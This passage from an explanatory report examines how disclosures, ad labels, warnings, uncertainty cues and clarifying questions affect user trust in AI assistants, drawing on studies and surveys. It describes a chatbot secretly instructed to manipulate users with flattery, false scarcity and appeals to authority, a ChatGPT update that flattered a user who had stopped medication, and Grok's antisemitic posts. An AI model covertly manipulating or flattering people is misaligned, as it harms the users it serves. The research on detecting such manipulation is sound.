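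The effect may not be the same size in advertising. The card revealed an order to hide the goal, which is more damning than the goal itself, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot separate the effects of the two. No company would print such a disclosure next to an ad. The researchers also chose 60 policy issues on which people had proved easy to persuade. They report that the disclosure reduced persuasion on every issue, but their statistical method pulls the estimate for each one towards the average, so this is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it sounds.

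Being less persuaded can also leave someone worse informed, if they dismiss a sound argument because of who is making it. The chatbot had instructions to use facts, and the experiment didn't measure whether participants became better at telling its good arguments from its bad ones.

### Exposing manipulation as it happens

A second experiment used personal advice, which is closer to how people use assistants. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 American adults to discuss a topic of their choice with a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful aim. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. It used tactics such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

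About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on it put a small tag on each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could click on a tagged reply to highlight the relevant phrase and see the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

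Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Without DISARM, they moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. With DISARM, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The next table shows how they rated the chatbot on seven-point scales before the researchers revealed its aim to everyone.

| Rating | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
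| Had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| Sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 |
| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| Would act on some of its advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

People who saw no warnings were fairly confident that a chatbot working against them meant well. With warnings, ratings of the chatbot's capability fell less than the other ratings, which fits the idea that users distinguish competence from honesty. But capability ratings still fell by a full point, so users don't separate the two completely. They may think the advice itself is worse once someone has pointed out the manipulation.

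After participants learned about the hidden aim, those who had used the ordinary chat window lowered their ratings of the advice but still rated it higher than the DISARM group did. Their intention to act on it averaged 3.63, compared with 2.81 in the DISARM group. So learning about a motive afterwards may not fully undo the influence of advice a person has already accepted.

Participants also trusted AI assistants in general less after learning about the chatbot's aim than they had before the conversation. Their belief that assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 to 4.52 in the ordinary group and from 4.83 to 4.26 in the DISARM group. They became less comfortable acting on an assistant's advice without checking it, and they thought assistants less competent. Their belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18 in the DISARM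 group but hardly changed in the ordinary group (4.60 to 4.54).

Smith and colleagues conclude that exposure to a manipulative chatbot eroded trust in AI generally, but their design doesn't show that exposure was the cause. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot and was told about the manipulation afterwards, so being told might have been enough to reduce trust. If so, a news story about a manipulative assistant could lower trust among people who have never used it.

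DISARM also uses information that users are unlikely to have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down the tactic and incentive it planned to use, and the interface drew on this plan. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels agreed with human judges' labels barely more often than by chance, and the two human judges agreed only moderately with each other. No participants received false warnings about an honest chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether they were responding to the manipulation or just to being warned.

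Even when participants could see the tags, fewer than 5% of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, and about 40% contained no resistance. More often, they disputed its arguments or tried to change its behaviour. One participant asked, "could you stop pushing the paid apps". A company that searched its logs for accusations of bias would miss most of this distrust.

### Why "Sponsored" labels did less

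These effects are much larger than the effect of labels on book choices, which Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. The difference is unlikely to be just noise. In their bookshop, sales talk raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about 34 points over neutral descriptions. If labels had halved that increase, the share would have fallen by 17 points, slightly more than the largest fall compatible with the data.

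One possible reason is that a "Sponsored" label shows that someone paid, but not what they paid for. Users can't learn from it that the assistant has been instructed to promote one book and may be describing the others flatly. The card in the political experiment quoted the assistant's instructions, and DISARM pointed to the exact phrase that was influencing the user.

Another possible explanation is that people already expect shops to sell things. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research suggesting that a disclosure changes responses when it reveals an intent people hadn't recognised, but has little effect when the intent is obvious. Participants in the bookshop also had less reason to resist than someone who learns that a chatbot is pushing them towards risky investments, because the sponsored books were free and, on average, no worse than the others.

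All of this is untested. An experiment would have to use the same shop to compare a "Sponsored" label with a full statement of the assistant's instructions, and preferably vary how bad the sponsored product is.

However, telling users how an assistant behaves does not always reduce its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied flattery rather than sales. Its 2,610 participants described a real conflict from their lives to a chatbot that had been instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same banner with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

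Both warnings lowered trust, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither significantly changed how strongly participants believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that warnings can change how people see an AI without reducing its influence. They suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not change, and that people may not think a general warning applies to them. They did not test either explanation.

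The gap between the warnings' effects on trust and on influence may be smaller than reported. The warnings reduced participants' belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and their trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11. Only one of the two effects was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish a difference between them. The experiment does show that a mild, general warning has a small effect at best. Its banner also described only what the chatbot "may" do, whereas the card in the political experiment stated what the chatbot would do.

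### When disclosure backfires

Research on human advisers, cited by Smith and colleagues, gives another reason for caution about labels. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports that people can give biased advice too much weight despite a disclosure. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports that a disclosure can even make people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

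Disclosing a commercial motive can make people trust advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it. Suppose a doctor recommends a drug trial and mentions that he earns a fee for every patient who joins. The patient now trusts the recommendation less, but says yes because refusing might look like an accusation of greed. The disclosure could affect the doctor too, since he may feel free to press harder once he has given fair warning.

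It is unclear how much of this applies to software. Most people can refuse a chatbot's suggestion without worrying about its feelings, although someone who treats it as a friend might find this harder. The adviser's side of the problem could still arise if a company wrote pushier instructions once a label had satisfied its lawyers. Neither of the experiments with large effects could have detected this, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave the chatbot no information about which card a participant had seen, and the chatbot in the DISARM experiment had the same instructions for both groups.

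A warning may also reassure people too much. Smith and colleagues use the term "protective honeypot" for an interface that alerts users to manipulation but implies that it is safe to carry on talking. Sometimes it would be better to close the window and ask somebody else, but participants in their study couldn't do that because they had to send at least seven messages.

### Suspicion without a payment

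People can also suspect a paid promotion where there is none. In early December 2025, two months before OpenAI began testing ads, paying ChatGPT subscribers complained about promotional messages for companies such as Peloton and Target, according to *OpenAI says it’s turned off app suggestions that look like ads*. OpenAI replied that it was only testing ways to show apps built for ChatGPT, and that the suggestions had "no financial component". One of the subscribers told the company not to insult its paying users.

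Two OpenAI executives responded differently, in posts reproduced by TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* (2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that there were no live tests of ads and that any screenshots were "either not real or not ads". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, agreed that anything that feels like an ad needs careful handling, and wrote that "we fell short". He added that OpenAI had turned off the suggestions while it improved the model's precision and looked at better controls for users.

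Turley denied a breach of integrity, while Chen apologised for something closer to a breach of ability, a feature that suggested the wrong app at the wrong time. If OpenAI's account is correct, both statements were accurate. But subscribers couldn't check that account, and an app suggestion looked the same to them as an ad would have. One user quoted by TechRadar argued that the suggestions were "still eroding trust" because they felt like ads.

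The suspicion had some basis. Even without a payment for each suggestion, OpenAI and the companies whose apps appeared on its new platform stood to gain from people using it. The users also seem to have been right that the suggestion didn't serve them, although apparently no one had paid for it.

In the example of the carpet stain, the drop in the user's confidence depended heavily on how rarely an impartial assistant makes odd product mentions. If it does so 10% of the time rather than 2%, because of clumsy features or famous brands in its training text, then one mention lowers the user's confidence from 95% to about 83%, not to 49%. Users who don't know about these innocent causes will be too suspicious. A company can therefore lose trust through badly aimed suggestions that earn it nothing.

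Complaints on social media can't show how many users felt this way, or whether they used ChatGPT less. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) describes "rampant speculation" about paid placements in ChatGPT's answers, but that speculation can't show either of these things. The essay takes it as a sign that users aren't convinced by OpenAI's promises, which is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many users doubt them.

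### Does an ad beside an answer reduce trust in the answer?

There is very little direct evidence on how a labelled ad beneath an answer affects trust, although this is the kind of advertising that ChatGPT's users see. An experiment could show people identical answers with or without such an ad and measure whether they trust and follow them. Nobody appears to have published one, though it may exist.

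The closest substitute for a test of ads in a separate box is the chatbot experiment by Tang and colleagues, which put the ads inside the answers. Even so, participants' ratings of GPT-4o suggested that labelled ads need not make a chatbot seem less credible. Some participants objected to any advertising in a chatbot. One regarded the chatbot as "informational or educational (like a library or school)" and felt that ads made it less so. That objection could also apply to ads in a separate box, which the experiment didn't test.

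Benchmarks for advertising in chatbots also report on trust, but they don't settle how a suspected commercial motive affects it. In *GEM-Bench* (2025), language models scored one way of adding ads up to 62.9% higher on trust than another. *AdSteer* (2026) likewise has a language model judge whether users would suspect "hidden motives". These scores are predictions of human trust, and the scores alone can't show whether the predictions are accurate. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asks people which version of an answer feels more trustworthy and less manipulative, but both versions contain an ad, so the choice can't show whether having no ad would be better.

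In February 2026, an Ipsos poll found that 63% of American adults thought ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* (2026). *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a much smaller survey of 48 people, in which 64.6% called ads in chatbots' responses unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. These answers show that people dislike the idea of such ads, but what people expect to feel is a poor predictor of how they will react to a small ad under a recipe, especially since many people don't notice ads or get used to them.

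OpenAI has data from real use. In an update of 26 March 2026 to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, about six weeks after the test began, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". The statement included no figures or definition of the metrics, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result. An average over all users could also hide a fall among the people who saw the most ads. The report is still weak evidence against a large and immediate loss of trust.

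A labelled ad box below an answer could lower or raise users' trust in that answer. It reminds users that the company earns money from advertisers, which could make them doubt the answer. It also shows them which content is paid for, which could make the rest seem less biased. Erickson argues that clearly separating ads may benefit companies in the long run because it causes less distrust than disguising them.

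Trust may depend heavily on how closely the ad resembles the answer. If someone asks for quick dinners and the answer suggests a meal kit above an ad for the same brand, the match looks like proof that the brand paid for the suggestion. But OpenAI chooses ads to suit the conversation, so some answers will look paid for even if advertisers have no influence on them, and this will happen more often the better the matching works.

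## How has the public responded to errors and ads in real products?

Surveys so far show rapid growth in the use of AI assistants, so errors and advertising don't appear to be driving large numbers of people away. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% used chatbots in February 2026. The figure was 33% in August 2024, when Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, rather than whether they "ever use" one. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could say yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the change in wording probably hides some of the growth.

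Other surveys show the same trend. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, has tracked weekly use of generative AI in six countries since 2024, and *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises its latest results. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year, and its article *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the figures up to 2025.

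| People who use AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, any chatbot (Pew) | – | 33% | – | 49% |
| US adults, ChatGPT (Pew) | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| Adults in six countries, weekly (Reuters Institute) | – | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Developers, for programming (Stack Overflow) | 44% | 62% | 79% | – |

The last row has no figure for 2026 because Stack Overflow changed its question that year. Our World in Data warns that these developers are not a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

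People are using AI more, but they aren't happier about it. In Pew's survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most but were more likely than older people to expect harm. In both 2024 and 2026, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, so use grew even though confidence in the companies did not.

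However, these questions are about AI in general, and someone who fears that AI will take their job can still believe its advice on removing a stain.

### Do people trust the answers?

Most people who ask assistants for information trust the answers. Simon reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of nine countries, three quarters of the people who asked AI factual questions believed its answers, as did 76% of those who asked for advice and 72% of those who asked for news. But people who distrust an assistant's answers have little reason to keep asking it questions, so these percentages leave out many sceptics.

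A larger survey by the same institute included them. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), only 20% of people trusted news from chatbots. The figure was 44% among users and 17% among everyone else. For these numbers to average out at 20%, users can make up only about 11% of the sample:

0.11 × 44% + 0.89 × 17% ≈ 20%

The headline figure therefore mostly reflects the views of people who don't get news from chatbots. It's less clear why 44% of users trusted chatbots for news in this survey and 72% in the other. The surveys covered different countries, and people may trust the answers to their own questions more than they trust chatbots as a news source in general.

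In countries where people trust chatbots more, they also tend to use them more for news, and this relationship is stronger than it is for social media. The Reuters Institute suggests that people come across news on social media by accident but have to decide to ask a chatbot for it, so trust matters more for chatbots. Use could also increase trust, if people who try chatbots find they work better than expected.

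Between 2024 and 2025, developers used AI more but trusted it less. The share who trusted the accuracy of its output fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*. Use rose by 17 percentage points. Developers may have lost trust as they ran into more errors, but some of the fall could also come from sceptics who had just started using AI, perhaps because their employers wanted them to.

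In 2026 trust appeared to recover dramatically. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announced that over 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures aren't comparable. The earlier survey reported how many developers trusted or distrusted AI's accuracy, while the new one asked how much they trusted its output "as part of your workflow" and let them choose between these answers:

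| Answer in 2026 | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% |

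The 87% combines every answer except the fourth and the last. More than half of it comes from people who trust AI when they can easily check its work. This is sensible but involves little trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because someone who checks everything is hardly vulnerable to a mistake. A developer who works this way could easily have said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy. Only 6.6% would rely on AI for important decisions.

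Developers' attitudes to using AI seem to have recovered only slightly, if at all. In 2026, 62% had a favourable attitude, compared with 60% in 2025 and over 70% in 2023 and 2024.

### Four public errors

These surveys can show whether use fell noticeably after errors that made the news, though none was designed to measure the effect of a particular mistake.

The best-known case is from May 2024, when Google introduced its AI Overviews search summaries to everyone in the United States. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of summaries that recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that some of the screenshots were fake and that others came from odd questions with little serious material about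 them online. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and forum posts as sources. In October it extended the summaries to more than 100 countries.

People have kept reading AI summaries in search results, with 60% of US adults telling Pew in February 2026 that they do. But in a Gartner (2025) survey of 377 American consumers from its own panel, 53% distrusted AI-powered search results a year after the pizza episode, and 61% wanted to be able to turn the summaries off. Without a figure from before May 2024, nobody can say how much of this distrust the errors caused. Continued reading is also weak evidence that people forgave the errors, since Google puts the summaries where people are already looking.

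On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse bad ideas. In one widely shared conversation, it praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and admitted that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

The share of US adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 34% shortly before this episode to 44% a year later, according to Pew. OpenAI's count of weekly users grew from about 500 million at the end of March 2025 to 800 million in October. Any loss of users was therefore small or brief compared with the growth, although use might have grown faster without the episode. Flattery is also an unusual error because many users enjoy it, and those who saw nothing wrong had no reason to leave.

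The third case looked more like a failure of values. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its maker, xAI, deleted posts, apologised and said a code change had made Grok echo extremist posts by X's users. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, the day after the worst of the posts.

People who read about this could conclude that xAI had been careless, or that Grok's behaviour reflected what its owner wanted, which would be a breach of integrity. Grok clearly kept an audience, with 8% of US adults using it in February 2026. Pew had not published an earlier figure for comparison, so it is impossible to tell whether Grok lost some of its earlier users and replaced them with new ones.

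In January 2026, The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews had given misleading health information. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists said was the opposite of what patients need. Others gave normal ranges for liver tests without the context needed to interpret them. Google defended the overall quality of its summaries but removed them for some searches about liver tests.

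Anyone could see that putting glue on pizza was wrong, but most readers would not have noticed the errors about cancer and liver tests if specialists hadn't pointed them out. Pew's survey, conducted about six weeks after the first report, found that 20% of US adults, or 42% of chatbot users, went to chatbots for medical advice. The question was about chatbots rather than search summaries, and there was no earlier figure to compare with, but the result shows that many people were using AI for health while its mistakes were in the news.

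Surveys this size could also miss a real reaction. Pew's margin of error is 1.6 points, so two such surveys have to differ by more than about 2.3 points (1.6 × √2) before the difference is distinguishable from chance. If a scandal made 2% of American adults (around five million people) give up chatbots, the drop might not show up, especially if even more people were starting to use them.

### What OpenAI's figures on ads can show

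Ads may do more lasting damage than errors, because people see them every day and can't dismiss them as a glitch. OpenAI has published two findings on this, and both look reassuring. In the first, from March 2026, it said that ads had not affected its measures of trust, which it did not define. Few people had seen many ads by then.

According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain*, about 85% of ChatGPT's estimated 94.7 million American users were eligible to see ads. But gentic.news reported that OpenAI showed ads to fewer than 20% of eligible users on any given day, or at most about 16 million people. In a hypothetical example, if trust fell by five points among the 20% who saw ads and stayed the same among the rest, the average over all eligible users would fall by only one point, which OpenAI could easily have attributed to chance.

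Exposure to ads grew sharply after the March report. *Does ChatGPT Have Ads?*, by cloro, a company that monitors AI answers, found ads in about 0.42% of ChatGPT's responses in early and mid May and in 26.5% on 26 May, when the US figure was 49.1%. These percentages depend on which prompts cloro uses, so they don't describe what a typical user sees. Still, trust measured in March is weak evidence of how users felt once ads had become common.

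The second figure came in June, when OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said that users were closing ads half as often as in February. EMARKETER's *OpenAI makes its case for ChatGPT ads at Cannes Lions* took this as a sign that the ads had become more relevant. OpenAI treats dismissals as a proxy for relevance, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI says ChatGPT users are dismissing ads 50% less often since February* (2026).

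Better ad matching could explain the drop, but so could habit, since people who close the first few ads often learn to ignore the rest. The rate would also fall if the people who most disliked ads stopped seeing them. Free users can turn ads off, and anyone can upgrade to a plan without them or leave.

This last effect could be large. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 100 hate ads and close 10% of those they see, while the other 900 close 1%. If they all see the same number of ads:

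dismissal rate = (100 × 10% + 900 × 1%) ÷ 1,000 = 1.9%

If the 100 then turn off ads, upgrade or quit, the rate drops to 1.0%. It has almost halved, although the ads haven't improved and nobody has changed their mind. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to follow the same users from February onwards and count those who left.

Even a real fall in ad dismissals would be better evidence of how users feel about the ads than of whether they trust the answers. A user may leave an ad for hiking boots on the screen because it's harmless, and still wonder whether the answer above it recommends boots because an advertiser paid.

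### What people say about ads, and whether they leave

In surveys, people expect ads to damage their trust. In the Ipsos poll mentioned earlier, 27% of Americans strongly agreed that ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less, 36% somewhat agreed, and 24% disagreed, according to Search Engine Journal. EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI* dates the poll to 27 and 28 January 2026. ChatGPT had no ads until 9 February, so most respondents were predicting their reaction to something they had not seen.

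In early February, the research company Forrester asked 409 people in the United States, Britain and Canada a different question and got a more favorable response. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* concluded that the vast majority would accept some ads in return for free access, provided the ads were easy to ignore, privacy was not a concern and the answers seemed unbiased. The participants belonged to Forrester's own online community, and the company did not weight the results to represent the population.

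The two polls are compatible. People can tolerate something that lowers their trust if the alternative is paying, and the Forrester poll reminded them of what they were getting in return. But their tolerance is conditional on unbiased answers, which users can't check, so it depends on believing OpenAI's promise of answer independence.

Some people did more than complain. Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials attacking OpenAI's decision to sell ads, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that Claude's daily users then rose by 11%. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT gathered more than 200,000 sign-ups from late January.

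Both numbers are small next to ChatGPT's audience. Pew found that 6% of US adults used Claude in February, shortly after the commercials, and 44% used ChatGPT. If Claude's total number of users had also grown by 11%, the new users would be about 0.6% of adults. They could have first learned of Claude from the commercials, and could have kept using ChatGPT too. The 200,000 sign-ups equal about 0.2% of ChatGPT's estimated American users. Signing up is also easier than cancelling, and people could sign up for reasons unrelated to ads.

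There is no sign that users have left in large numbers, and the evidence that a smaller number have left is weak. Comparing monthly cancellations among similar users who did and did not see ads would show whether ads drove people away, but only OpenAI can collect that data.

### Why people use assistants they say they distrust

The people who distrust chatbots and the people who use them are often different people, as the figures for news showed. Half of American adults don't use chatbots at all. When Pew asked them why, six in ten said a lack of interest was a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. This partly explains how a national poll can find both widespread distrust and widespread use, even if few people distrust the chatbots they use.

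Many people, especially developers, use AI without fully trusting it, partly because it is convenient. In the nine countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, 64% said they used AI because it gave them a faster and easier answer, and 56% because they could ask in ordinary language. Only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources, and Simon concludes that trust is not the main reason people use these systems.

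The 21% includes only people who thought AI was *more* reliable than the alternatives. It leaves out anyone who considers an assistant and a search engine equally reliable and picks the assistant because it is quicker. Most people who asked factual questions did trust the answers. Convenience may explain why people choose an assistant over another source they trust just as much, but that doesn't mean they would accept answers they believed to be bad.

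Another reason is that people can choose which tasks to trust AI with. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% used AI to write code in areas they already knew, and 61% used it to find bugs. Only 20% used it to deploy, run or fix live systems, where a mistake can affect customers immediately. One would expect this pattern if people trust AI when they can verify its work. Developers can run code to see whether it works, but someone asking about a drug interaction can't test the answer that way.

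People can also use an assistant they distrust if they check what it tells them. Only 1% of the developers in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) used AI alone, and 58% combined it with technical documentation. News readers also report a fair amount of checking. Across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source. Allowing for rounding, that is between 37% and 53% of those who used chatbots for news. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news.

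But the Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember how often they click or give the answer that sounds responsible. The browser records in *The Decision to Verify* suggest less checking, since almost a third of participants never opened an ordinary website. People who use documentation alongside AI also may not check each answer against it. Checking explains some of the continued use, but probably less than people's own accounts suggest.

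The lack of an alternative matters most where AI is built into another product. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 57% had seen or engaged with an AI answer in a search engine during the past week, and many of them had only typed in a search. Workplaces may also leave people little choice. Stack Overflow's summary of its 2026 survey describes developers as under pressure to "get onboard or get left behind", though this is the company's comment, not a survey result. Lack of an alternative is a weaker explanation for the use of chatbots outside work. Half of Americans don't use them, and people who use AI for information report using search engines less, so they are giving up an alternative they still have.

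People may also not fully mean what they say. Telling a pollster that ads would ruin your trust is easy, while switching assistants means learning a new one and perhaps losing years of saved conversations. This objection applies especially to the Ipsos figure because respondents were only imagining the ads.

Stated distrust is nevertheless related to what people do. Trust in chatbots correlates with using them for news, both across countries and among individuals. Among developers, 47% of weekly users called a lack of trust in the results a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Distrust may lead some developers to use AI less, or daily use may teach them when they can rely on it. The difference is only nine points, though, and more than a third of daily users still see distrust as a barrier.

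## Which product designs keep trust in line with reliability?

A good design makes people more likely to accept an assistant's right answers and less likely to accept its wrong ones. A design that only raises trust fails, because people then accept more mistakes too. A simple test is the share of right answers people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. The user in the earlier 100-question example accepted 85% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a gap of 15 points. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a gap of zero, whether they trust everything or nothing.

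### Expressing uncertainty

An assistant could help users trust its right answers more than its wrong ones by sounding doubtful when it is likely to be wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions. When the model expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants relied less on its wrong answers and got more questions right. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that impersonal wording ("There is uncertainty, but...") worked less well.

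The main drawback of hedging is that people may ignore right answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". Suppose an assistant hedges like this on 100 answers, of which 60 are right (an invented figure). If users ignore them all, they avoid 40 mistakes but lose 60 right answers, which leaves them worse off unless they have a better source.

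Wording also gives designers only imprecise control over reliance. "I'm pretty sure it's" led to reliance 52% of the time and "I'm pretty certain it's" 80%, although few writers would intend a difference. The percentages come in steps of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so this difference could be due to chance.

Villavicencio and colleagues tried more precise displays. They asked 192 graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and showed them a language model's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow the answer's links or search the web before deciding.

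| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Shading on uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

None of the displays widened the gap, and the narrower gap with a single score could be due to chance. Shading made people agree with the model more often overall. Scores for each step made them check less. They clicked on links about 43% less often and ran 28% fewer web searches than the group without scores. The displays didn't significantly change how long people took or how many questions they got right.

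The quality of the scores may explain this result. By design, the experiment used a model's ordinary confidence estimates, which are often high even when the answer is wrong. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and now old. The experiment is therefore better evidence against displaying poor estimates than against displaying uncertainty, since earlier research found that people judged answers better when the wording matched the model's confidence.

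Companies also have a reason to avoid hedging. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which human raters often preferred confident answers whether or not they were correct. Developers use such ratings to train models, so training can reward a confident tone.

### Combining doubt with a source

Showing sources can keep trust in line with reliability, which the uncertainty displays failed to do. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper on showing the evidence behind answers, cites an experiment in which verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. But sources only help this way if people open them, and even random citations can raise trust.

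Hedging an answer might prompt people to check its source. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in a pilot, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, presented at a workshop in November 2025. Participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. The hedge lowered acceptance from 60% to 50% when the source had nothing to do with the answer, and from 63% to 57% when the source matched.

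The pilot had only six participants. Each acceptance percentage covers 60 answers, so the hedge reduced acceptances by six with unrelated sources and by four with matching ones. The conclusion that hedging works especially well against bad citations is based on a difference of two answers.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. They imply that participants who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation but only about 62% of those with a matching one, although they could hardly have known whether the citation matched. Sohn and colleagues also report acceptance by whether the source matched, not by whether the answer was right, so the difference in acceptance between right and wrong answers is unknown. The increase in checking is large enough to justify a proper experiment, which should also measure how long checking takes.

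### General disclaimers

A line such as "AI can make mistakes" costs the company almost nothing and takes a second or two to read. But if the same line appears under every answer, readers can't use it to identify which answers are wrong. It can help them trust right answers more than wrong ones only indirectly, by persuading them to check.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 across all the passages. How much people said the disclaimer had influenced them did not differ significantly with its position. One participant trusted the information more because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

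This is weak evidence that disclaimers fail. Todkar did not vary whether the passages were accurate, so high trust in them may have been justified. The measure of influence is also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, only slightly below the 3.40 from people who saw it in bold.

Other experiments on warnings had mixed results. In research by Jones and colleagues, participants followed bad advice even after reading a warning, but *PaperTrail* cites a controlled trial in which a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen was effective. That effect could fade in real products, where users would see the disclaimer constantly.

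### Clarifying questions

Assistants increasingly ask about a user's preferences before they answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's scrutiny of the answer. Their 180 participants each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Half of them first answered two questions, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves. The assistant then made a recommendation for each decision. One recommendation met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

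| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Gap in points | 22 | 24 |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Average time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |

The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect parts of the plan, and the gap between the two barely changed. Participants who were asked questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, yet their trust ratings did not differ significantly from the other group's. They were more likely to accept a mistake in the part of the plan they had just discussed (60%) than a mistake elsewhere (43%). Seeing their own choice in the answer may have made that part feel settled.

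Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. When the assistant asked no questions, it picked people's preferences at random, so they had good reason to ask for changes even to an answer that met every requirement. The measurements also overstate the time saved, because they leave out the time people spent on the questions.

Whether the questions do more good than harm depends on how often the assistant is right and how harmful its wrong answers are. If 80 of every 100 answers are right, the questions would lead people to accept 12 more right answers and between two and three more wrong ones. That is worthwhile for choosing earbuds, but not if each wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good.

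Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant should run extra checks on the parts of its answer that it has asked the user about, since users are likely to be less careful with those parts.

### Prompts to check

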